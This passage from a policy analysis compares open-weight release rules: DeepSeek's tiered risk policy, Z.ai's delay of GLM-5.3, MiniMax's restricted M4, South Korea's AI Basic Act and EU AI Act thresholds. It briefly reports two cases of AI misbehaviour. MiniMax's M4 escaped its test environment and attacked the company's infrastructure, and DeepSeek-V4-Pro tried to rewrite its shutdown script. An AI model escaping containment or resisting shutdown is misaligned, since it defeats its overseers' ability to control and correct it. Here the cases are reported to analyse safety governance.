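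| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, AI21, Alibaba (Qwen) | no | no | none |

The scores measure how detailed a company's written commitments are, not how carefully it tests its models or whether it keeps its promises. Cohere's 8% means it had promised little that an outsider could check. It is not evidence that Cohere's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's, which are far more capable.

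The study is most useful for describing a checkable rule, one that lets an outsider who knows the measurements predict the company's decision. The company first states how much risk it will accept, then turns this into paired thresholds. If a model's score on a dangerous task reaches one level, the safeguards must reach another, or the company pauses. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can solve half of a set of professional hacking challenges, its safeguards must withstand 100 hours of expert attack.

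All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision.

Stelling and colleagues list three ways to keep risk down: security that prevents theft of the weights, filters, monitoring and other safeguards against misuse, and positive evidence that a model is safe. Once a developer publishes the weights, preventing theft is pointless and the developer cannot enforce the safeguards, so a framework for open weights must concentrate on the decision to publish.

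### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, but on 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its Systemic Risk Management Policy in the Transparency Center section of its website. The company restated its commitment to open weights. It also set conditions under which it would not release them, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported.

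The policy covers four risk areas. Frontier labs also test for the first two, cyberattacks and chemical or biological harm. The third is harmful manipulation, meaning large-scale persuasion or deception. The fourth is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, for example because it copies or improves itself.

In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is inclined to. That distinction offers less protection once users can fine-tune the downloaded weights.

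The answer to the last question depends on how people get the model, so DeepSeek requires a separate assessment and approval for hosting the model and for releasing its weights. A model can be approved as a web service, where filters surround it, but rejected as a download.

DeepSeek then compares the model with two groups of existing models: open-weight models, and the leading models that users can reach only through a controlled service. Write *m* for the new model's level in one risk area, *o* for the level of the strongest open-weight model and *f* for the level of the leading closed models. The tiers are then:

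- L1 if *m* < *o*
- L2 if *o* ≤ *m* < *f*
- L3 if *m* ≥ *f*

DeepSeek assigns each area its own tier (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model that is mediocre overall can still reach L3 in one area. The table follows 程's fuller account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), except for the committee's role at L3, which comes from ChinaTechNews.

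| Tier | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | the standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | a red-line analysis; strict safeguards, with preference for those that still work after release; tests without external filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | a red-line analysis showing an internally documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line; approval by the ethics committee |

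DeepSeek assigns tiers by comparing a model with its rivals. It also sets red lines, which are levels of risk it considers unacceptable whatever other models can do. The company took its categories of red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

For each harm, DeepSeek records its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty of the estimate, and how much the release would add to it, both on its own and combined with what is already available. It also weighs benefits, such as letting defenders run the model on their own machines and outside developers build safety tools on it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead and can instead pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

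The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts as needed. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. Its framework specifies who decides, which most of the frameworks in SaferAI's study did not. But the committee includes members from teams that built the model or will sell it, and no outsider is guaranteed a vote.

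DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose release. Each card is to include the risk areas the company tested, a summary of the results (including any from outside evaluators), and the company's reasons for releasing the model. The V4 technical report had no safety section, so keeping this promise would be a large change.

### One model, four tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and measures each risk area on a scale from 0 to 100. All the numbers here are invented.

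| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 48 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 61 | 58 | 60 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 44 | 63 | L1 |
| Average | 55.25 | 55.5 | 69.5 | – |

On average, the new model is slightly weaker than the best open model, and a single overall score would have put it in L1. DeepSeek uses separate tiers, which reveal the model's unusually strong ability to manipulate.

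DeepSeek opens the hosted version first, after testing it with filters on and finding that they block most attempts at mass persuasion. While it continues to assess whether to publish the weights, it keeps them on its servers and has to protect them against theft.

To assess the weights, the evaluators switch off the filters and test all four areas again. Because of the cyber result, the developer must do a red-line analysis and use safeguards that still work after people download the weights, such as removing hacking material from the training data. The committee then considers whether to give some users access before others, and the developer can release the weights only if the committee approves.

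The manipulation result is the main obstacle. DeepSeek has to show that the remaining risk is below the red line by some margin, and record that margin. If it cannot, it does not publish the weights. It could also retrain the model to be less persuasive. If the score fell from 61 to 59, the model would move from L3 to L2 and DeepSeek would no longer need to document a margin, even though two runs of the same test could easily differ by two points.

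### Terms the policy leaves open

For the strongest models, the decision depends mostly on the red line and the margin, and neither has a published number. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and does not promise to publish its full analyses of the margin, according to ChinaTechNews. 程 also calls measuring the margin an unsolved problem. Nobody knows exactly which benchmark score makes a model dangerous, so there is good reason to avoid false precision. But without a number, or at least a description of the evidence required, outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek kept to its policy or relaxed it under pressure.

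The choice of test can also decide a model's tier. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored above every closed model in the company's comparison on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find vulnerabilities, but far below the best model on ExploitGym, which requires working attacks. Under DeepSeek's rules, the CyberGym result would put GLM-5.3 in L3 for cyberattacks, but the ExploitGym result would not. A cautious developer would use the higher tier, but would have to commit to that before seeing the results.

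A second difficulty is that the tiers assume the best closed model is ahead of the best open one, which was not the case on CyberGym. The open GLM-5.3 scored higher than the closed Fable 5, so a new model scoring between them would have been in both L1 (below the open reference) and L3 (above the closed one). Newer closed models may since have restored the usual order, but open models could overtake them again in a single field.

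It is also unclear whether DeepSeek compares abilities or risks. 刘 describes a model at L1 as less capable than the strongest open model, while 程 describes it as less risky. A closed model's abilities and risks can differ greatly, because its developer's controls can keep a hosted model that is excellent at hacking from causing much harm. If DeepSeek compares risks, an open model could reach L3 with much weaker abilities than the closed model it is compared with.

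In November 2026, Concordia AI published an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters, compared with 12% with them on. A developer that tested only its hosted service, with filters on, would underestimate how often the downloaded model behaves this way.

An attacker would remove both the filters and the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights. Those refusals can hide an ability, as they did in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss-120b. If DeepSeek's test removes only the filters, it could place a model in L1 that would reach L2 or L3 after a few minutes of fine-tuning. DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring its evaluators to remove the refusals too.

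The policy also relies partly on licence terms. According to 程, DeepSeek says its licences and acceptable use terms cover the harms in all four areas. Yet it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which forbids no uses. To forbid uses that cause these harms, DeepSeek would have to either change its licence or publish a separate use policy, which would be as hard to enforce as Alibaba's policy for Qwen.

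### The delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had faced a similar decision in August 2026 but had no published policy of this kind. Its tests of GLM-5.3 showed that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected.

Z.ai announced the model in mid-August but withheld the weights, planning to wait about two weeks for additional safety evaluation and stronger controls. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It published the weights on 28 August under a new licence that requires some very large hosting companies to pass a security review.

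Two weeks is enough time for useful testing, since evaluators can run hundreds of hacking tasks in parallel, but it is a much less adequate head start for defenders. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Partners who used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw on the first day could not count on a fix reaching most users before anyone could download the model.

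The model card gives the hacking scores and test settings, but no safety results, no threshold that the model had to meet, and no indication of whether Z.ai changed the model during the delay. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests found little danger, found a danger that Z.ai then reduced, or found one that Z.ai decided to accept.

The delay was still more than a formality. Z.ai could have cancelled the release during those two weeks, which was no longer possible once the weights were public. It also gave up that time in a market where rivals appear every month.

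### The restricted version of MiniMax M4

MiniMax launched M4 in early December 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active for each token. MiniMax says it is among the best Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks the company examined.

MiniMax restricted some of its model's abilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a limited number of approved Chinese research institutions, according to an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The company had good reason for caution. It reported that, during testing and reinforcement learning, the model found and repaired many unknown high-severity flaws in widely used open-source code. The model also combined vulnerabilities to escape from its test environment, gain higher privileges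 on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its internal defences as a result.

Ma reports that M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known break, but CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes this to a separate model called MIM, which MiniMax keeps in-house and opens only to vetted researchers. CoinLab is a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source on this point.

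If a separate model broke the ciphers and MiniMax never publishes that model's weights, outsiders cannot recover its skill by fine-tuning M4, though they might train a similar one. If M4 itself has the skill and MiniMax only trained the public version to use it less, anyone with the weights might restore much of it with cheap fine-tuning.

A third possibility, between these two, is that the published weights never received the training in hacking. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 fields and then merged them, and a developer that works this way could leave a hacking specialist out of the public version. This would probably be harder to reverse than added refusals, although the model's general programming skill would still give an attacker a good start. MiniMax could show which method it used, and how well it worked, by publishing the results of an attempt to restore the missing abilities.

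| | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | MiniMax, M4 | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for caution | hacking scores above expectation | hacking and possibly code-breaking | comparison with existing models in four areas |
| Main measure | delay of about two weeks | weaker public version | conditions that depend on the tier |
| Special access | selected security partners | approved Chinese research institutions | staged release to be considered at L2 |
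| Published threshold | none | missing | relative tiers; no figure for the red line or margin |

Restricting some of a model's abilities preserves more of the benefit of an open release than withholding the model. A hospital that wants an assistant for its records loses nothing if the model is bad at breaking into servers. Security teams lose more, since they use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. Under MiniMax's plan, a foreign team that maintains a vulnerable open-source program would not get the stronger version, even though the flaws M4 found may be in that program.

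### Whether the accepted risk rises with each release

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have already published. A developer that measures risk this way can cite a competitor's earlier release to justify its own. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk against their competitors, and warned that the practice could weaken standards across the industry over time.

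How far this applies to DeepSeek depends on the model's tier. An L1 model is by definition weaker than the strongest open model in every risk area, so if the measurements are right, publishing it does not raise the highest capability available to an attacker. Publishing an L2 model does raise it, but DeepSeek does so only after a red-line analysis. In principle, a fixed red line therefore limits how far a series of DeepSeek's own releases can raise that capability.

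Other developers' releases get around that limit. Suppose the red line for cyberattacks is 80 on an invented scale.

| Step | Strongest open model beforehand | Leading closed model | New model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | DeepSeek, 60 | L2: DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis and publishes |
| 2 | 60 | 85 | another developer, 82 | published with no policy |
| 3 | 82 | 85 | DeepSeek, 81 | L1: the standard evaluation is enough |

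By the third step, the least careful developer in the market has in effect set the standard for everyone else. DeepSeek's model is above the red line but in the lowest tier, L1. The company's general rule against releasing models with unacceptable risk still applies, but L1 does not require the analysis that would show the model is above the red line.

DeepSeek could reply that withholding the third model would achieve little, because attackers can already download the stronger one. This marginal-risk argument is often right. Withholding a model that is no better than its rivals deprives hospitals and researchers of a useful tool and barely hinders criminals.

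A second dangerous model can add risk even if it scores slightly lower than one already released. It may run on cheaper hardware, work better in Korean or Chinese, or be easier to fine-tune. If hosting sites removed the first model, people could use the second instead. Because of measurement error, a model that scores one point lower may also be the stronger of the two. DeepSeek's plan to record the cumulative contribution of each release could capture some of this, but the company has not published a level at which that contribution would stop a release.

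The comparison with closed models also changes as frontier labs improve their models. The boundary of L3 rises, so a model that would have needed a documented margin one year may not need it the next. In December 2026, an open model that matched the biology skills of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could fall in L2 or even L1. Yet OpenAI had treated those skills as High capability in 2025, and they would give a person planning to make a pathogen just as much help as before.

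The objection therefore holds for L1 and is weaker for the higher tiers, provided DeepSeek keeps its red line where it is. DeepSeek could fix this fairly simply by carrying out a red-line analysis for every open-weight release, whatever its tier, and using the comparison with other models only to decide how thorough the analysis should be. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss-120b, which it checked against both a fixed level of danger and existing open models. DeepSeek could also keep one older model as a permanent reference and publish how much each new model differs from it, so outsiders could see how far the accepted level had moved.

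## South Korea's AI Basic Act

DeepSeek wrote its own risk policy and can change it at any time. South Korea has put some similar steps into law through its AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act), which came into force on 22 January 2026. The Act applies to companies that develop AI or provide services based on it, including foreign companies whose systems affect people in Korea. But its safety duties for the most powerful systems start at a level of training compute far above what any Korean developer is known to have used.

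The rules have four layers, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The Act sets out the duties, and a presidential decree adds details such as numerical thresholds. Notices from the Ministry of Science and ICT explain what companies must document and when they must file it. The ministry also publishes non-binding guidelines with examples and forms.

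*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes the Act and the ministry's guidelines in detail. Park, a law professor in Seoul, is a critic of the Act and sits on the presidential council on AI strategy. The table combines his account with *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

| Duties | What they apply to | Main requirements | Who has to comply, in the ministry's view |
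|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (Article 32) | systems above a compute threshold that meet two further conditions | assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents, report to the ministry | developers |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33–35) | systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as hiring and energy | check whether the system is high-impact; plan for risks, explanations, user protection and human oversight | mostly developers and service providers |
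| Transparency (Article 31) | generative AI and high-impact AI | tell users that they are dealing with AI; label generated content | service providers |

### The Article 32 test

A system has to meet three conditions before Article 32 applies, as 윤 (2026) explains in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*:

1. Its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
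3. Its risks could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

A dangerous system trained with less compute is therefore exempt, and so is a very large system that poses little risk.

The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in total over training, however long they take. Some English-language commentaries wrongly give it as 10²⁶ operations per second, a speed no company could reach. It would require about 44 billion of the Nvidia B200 chips that SK Telecom uses, all running at their peak.

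A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the total before training starts and check it afterwards, without waiting for agreement on how dangerous the model is. According to Baker Botts, the ministry's draft guidelines accepted three methods: a theoretical formula, a statistical estimate and hardware records. The other two conditions make the overall test less certain, because they depend on judgements of what counts as state-of-the-art or serious.

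### Whether any Korean model is covered

Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. That includes the first K-EXAONE, from LG AI Research. LG has since released a larger model, K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B, whose name indicates 750 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones. Under the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the number of training tokens it would need to reach the threshold is

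D = 10²⁶ / (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁴,

or about 450 trillion. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion.

The table gives the same calculation for other models. "Missing" means the same as in the earlier tables.

| Developer and model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Estimated compute as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 37 billion | 450 trillion | missing |
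| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 33 billion | 505 trillion | about 3% |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | missing | missing | missing |
| Naver, HyperCLOVA X | missing | missing | missing |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 40 billion | 417 trillion | about 7% |
| MiniMax, M4 | 66 billion | 253 trillion | missing |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 160 trillion | missing |

The estimate for A.X K2 leaves out later training stages such as reinforcement learning, which count toward "cumulative" compute. But to reach the threshold, SK Telecom would have had to use about 35 times as much compute on those stages as on pre-training. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP on the 512 chips it planned to use would take nearly seven years. The Korean flagship models are so far below the threshold that even large errors in these estimates would not put them above it.

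A few American models probably pass the compute condition. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but calls such figures speculative. Article 32 would apply to these models only if they also met the other two conditions.

A compute threshold can miss models that are skilled at hacking, such as MiniMax's M4. M4 would need roughly nine times as many training tokens as GLM-5 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so it is very likely exempt from Article 32, even if MiniMax offers it to Korean customers.

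### What a covered company must do

A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life. It must also have a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results of this work to the science minister.

According to Baker Botts, the draft notice of September 2025 set four deadlines:

- three months after confirmation that the system is covered, for the first report
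- one month after a material change or the discovery of a new risk
- seven days after a serious incident
- once a year after that

If a system were confirmed as covered on 1 March, the draft would require the developer to file its first report by 1 June. If the developer found on 10 August that the system had become much better at hacking, it would have until 10 September to report this.

These deadlines work less well for open weights than for a hosted service, which the developer can still change after filing. Article 32 does not tie the first report to the release date, so a developer could publish the weights before the report was due. The developer would already have to be assessing risks by then, but the ministry might not see the results until people had downloaded the model.

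The Act also does not require the company to publish what it files with the ministry, so a hospital choosing a model might not be able to read the report.

### High-impact uses

For most companies, the duties on high-impact AI matter more than Article 32 because they depend on what a system does, not on its size. The Act lists ten areas of use, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, criminal investigations, hiring, loans, transport and school assessment, and the decree can add others. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), gives the Act's full list.

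An AI company has to check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to decide. If the system is high-impact, the company must:

- run a risk management plan
- explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as is technically feasible
- protect users
- assign people to supervise the system
- keep records of all this for five years

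It must also post the main points on its website or business premises, but may leave out trade secrets. Companies must also "endeavor" to assess effects on basic rights, but the ministry cannot penalise them for failing to do so.

The ministry has interpreted "high-impact" narrowly. Its guideline covers fully automated hiring, for example, but excludes most uses in which a person makes the final decision. According to Park, the ministry said few current uses qualify apart from self-driving cars at level 4 or above, which can drive without human help under certain conditions. Some products, including digital medical products, are exempt from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's laws.

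### Notices and labels for generative AI

The transparency duties apply to any generative AI, so they cover far more services. A provider must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI, for instance in its terms of use or on the screen, and must label the output.

A logo or a line of text is enough to label AI-generated content within a chatbot or game. If users can download or share the content, it needs a label that people can recognise or a mark that software can read. A provider that chooses the machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in words or speech, that AI generated the content. Realistic fake images, audio and video need a label that people can clearly recognise. Providers don't need to give notice or add labels if the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

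These rules have caused the most confusion. By September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The figures show where companies want help but don't measure how many comply.

### Who answers for downloaded weights

The Act defines a developer as anyone who "develops and provides" AI. Publishing weights seems to fit this definition, even if the company never runs the model for others. But a company that only publishes weights has few clear duties. Article 32 does not apply below the threshold, and the ministry makes service providers responsible for notices and labels. That leaves the advance check for high-impact AI and the duties that follow from it.

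It is unclear how a developer should carry out this check on a general-purpose model, which could be used to write poems or to reject loan applications. Park notes that the guidelines do not make clear whether such models are exempt from the high-impact rules. Under the guidelines, developers should also give service providers information and training. Upstage could do this for a customer that signs a contract, but not for a stranger who downloads Solar from Hugging Face.

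Suppose a start-up builds a fully automated hiring tool on an open-weight model and sells it to a retailer, which uses it to reject a job applicant. Under the ministry's guidelines, each party's status would probably be as follows.

| Party | Legal role | Main duties or protection |
|---|---|---|
| Company that published the weights | developer | has to check for high-impact use; further duties unclear |
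| Start-up that sells the hiring tool | service provider, and possibly a developer if it fine-tuned the model | high-impact duties, notices and labels |
| Retailer | user | no duties; the start-up has to protect it |
| Job applicant | affected person | covered only by the impact assessment, which the start-up has to "endeavor" to carry out |

The start-up therefore carries most of the responsibility, which makes sense because it chose what the tool is for and can test the finished product. It is harder to justify the guidelines' treatment of the retailer as somebody who needs protection, since the retailer makes the decision that harms the applicant. European law, by contrast, gives duties to the company that uses the tool.

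The gap may be wider if no start-up is involved. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the Act. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them. Kang called for clearer rules to prevent this reading, without claiming that it was correct.

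Open weights make Kang's case more likely because a bank can download a capable model and adapt it without buying a product. If the bank's argument succeeded, only the company that published the weights would still have duties, and it may not know that the bank is using its model.

Fine-tuning can also make liability unclear. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, asked how to divide responsibility when a model works properly at first but later training makes it defective. Park finds no rule for this in the statute or guidelines. Jeong also considers the Act's treatment of compensation inadequate and wants lawmakers to work out how existing liability law and insurance would apply. Until they do, someone harmed by a modified model may struggle to prove who introduced the fault.

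### Foreign developers

A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it passes any of several thresholds. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, these include total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of one million users a day in Korea. The representative helps with safety reports and high-impact AI.

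Mid-size developers could exceed the threshold for AI revenue. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about 16 times the threshold. If revenue from all countries counts, Z.ai would need a representative as soon as it offered its service in Korea without an office there. A developer that only publishes weights may earn nothing from its Korean users and cannot count them.

### Investigations and fines

The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct a problem or suspend a service. It can also fine a company up to 30 million won, about $20,000. According to Cooley, an American law firm, a company risks a fine if it:

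- fails to tell users about AI
- fails to appoint a required representative
- disobeys an order or refuses an inspection

A company that neglects its Article 32 duties would therefore normally face an order first, and a fine only if it ignored the order.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is 0.3% of the AI revenue at which a foreign company needs a representative (10 billion won). It would barely affect any of the developers surveyed. A suspension order could cost a company much more, but it would stop only a hosted service, not the use of downloaded weights.

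When the Act came into force, the ministry announced a grace period for investigations and fines that will last until at least 22 January 2027. Companies still have to comply during this period, but the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

### Changes during 2026

The amendments that took effect in 2026 mainly promoted the industry. The National Assembly passed one set in December 2025, and the last parts came into force on 21 July 2026. They encourage public bodies to buy AI products, help some people pay for AI services and support new research institutes, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). 이 reported in October that an amendment on sharing training data from government projects had passed. None of these changes lowers the Article 32 threshold.

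Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly filed nine bills to amend the Act, as 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would tighten the rules by letting the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. It could cover a model such as M4, which Article 32 probably does not. For open-weight models, though, designation would have to come before release to be useful.

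Another bill would split the labelling duty between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and service providers, who would add visible labels. This would give open-weight developers a new duty, but users who run a model themselves could probably remove the code that adds the marks.

More changes are likely. In November 2026 the council on AI strategy decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). It had already asked the ministry to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category and to adjust the duties for open-weight models where the company deploying them can be identified. The adjustment would make the start-up in the hiring example clearly responsible, but would not help when the deployer is unknown.

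### The sovereign model programme

The government also pays companies to build models. Its AI plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists securing AI models as one of its twelve areas of work. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver and NC AI (an affiliate of a games company), for a programme to develop "sovereign" foundation models. It dropped Naver and NC AI after the first round of evaluation in January 2026.

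The programme's most distinctive requirement is that teams design and pre-train their own models instead of fine-tuning foreign ones. Naver had trouble meeting this requirement because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. The programme also favours openness, and the teams published the weights of their first-round models on Hugging Face.

Training a model from scratch has some value for safety, because the team knows more about what went into it and doesn't inherit hidden weaknesses from another company's weights. But the model can still pick up another model's behaviour through training data, and a model trained entirely in Korea can be just as good at hacking as a foreign one.

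Safety played little part in the public debate over the first round, which centred on independence and performance. The ministry could change this through its funding terms, because supplying money and computing power gives it more influence over these teams than Article 32 does. It could ask each team to test for dangerous capabilities, using a copy of the model with its refusals removed, before publishing the weights. The companies would then have safety duties that matched their plans to release weights, even though their models were trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

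### The AI Safety Institute's role

Article 12 of the Act provides for the Korean AI Safety Institute, whose task Cooley describes as evaluating AI risk and developing standards. The ministry also made it responsible for the guideline on how companies should meet their Article 32 duties. However, companies send their Article 32 reports to the minister, and in August 2026 the institute still had no legal channel for receiving models before release. It is therefore much better placed to advise developers than to stop a dangerous release.

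### Too weak or too burdensome

Civil society groups think the Act does too little. When the government announced the draft decree in November 2025, these groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (2025). One complaint was that the definition of high-risk AI was too narrow. Korean rights groups had also wanted the Act to ban some uses outright, as European law does, but it bans none.

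Industry groups argued that regulation would make Korean AI less competitive. The think tank ITIF objects to the paperwork for high-impact AI. It also objects to the compute threshold because it considers compute a poor predictor of risk. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes dropping the threshold and letting the Safety Institute test deployed systems and publish the results. Park also wants the ministry to reconsider the threshold, since models can now gain ability by using more compute when they answer a question.

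The ministry says the Act is meant to manage risk and is not overregulation. It calls its approach "minimum regulation" and cites the grace period and help desk as support for companies. It defends the high-impact rules as preparation for future risks, which partly answers the complaint that they cover so little today. But it rejected reports that it had decided to postpone enforcement for three years, and a bill to do so failed to win enough support in committee.

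For open-weight developers, the criticism that the Act is too weak is more convincing when applied to severe risks. A Korean company can train a model, skip every test for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and publish the weights without breaching Article 32. The Act is easier to criticize as too burdensome in its treatment of high-impact uses, where the guidelines expect developers to monitor systems they cannot see. Removing those duties from developers would do the public little harm if the companies that deploy the models took them on.

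ITIF is right that compute is a rough measure, but waiting to test open-weight models until they are deployed would be too late. A better rule would require a basic dangerous-capability test before developers publish the weights of any capable model, and more thorough testing if the results are worrying. The ministry could keep the compute threshold as an additional trigger, so very large models would get close attention even if their initial test results raised no concerns.

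## European Union rules and Mistral

Safety duties under the European Union's AI Act start at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶. Some open-weight models have probably crossed the EU threshold. The Act also places lighter duties on the developers of nearly every general-purpose model offered in Europe, whether they are based there, like Mistral in Paris, or elsewhere, like Moonshot in Beijing.

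### Duties for general-purpose models

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. Z.ai's GLM-5 used nearly 70 times the threshold, so the current flagships of the developers surveyed almost certainly qualify.

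The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic legal duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the additional duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect the whole European market. The table also includes the duty to appoint a representative.

| Duty | Most models | Models that qualify for the open-source exemption | Models with systemic risk, under any licence |
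|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | yes | no | yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | no | no | yes |
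| Assess and reduce systemic risks | no | no | yes |
| Report serious incidents | no | no | yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse | no | no | yes |

The technical documentation must describe the developer's tests of the model and their results, but the public has no right to see it. The developer gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, when the office asks. The basic duties don't require developers to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

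Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GLM-5, that would be about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so someone who removes GLM-5's refusals and uploads the result has no duties under this part of the Act.

### The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption

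The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

A developer can argue in its notification to the Commission that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, so a developer that waits for the answer before starting its safety work risks breaching them. A mid-size company has a fair chance of winning this argument, since a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can now be well behind the frontier.

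The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Korean law does not yet allow this. Designation suits models like GLM-5.3, which scored high on hacking tests relative to the computing power used to train it.

### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The Commission adds that the developer must not charge for the model.

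The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list licence terms that disqualify a model as open-source. These include restrictions to research or non-commercial use, limits that apply above a certain number of users, and requirements to buy a separate licence for some commercial uses. A developer may still require credit and, in limited cases, forbid uses that seriously endanger safety or basic rights. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences clearly qualify as open-source.

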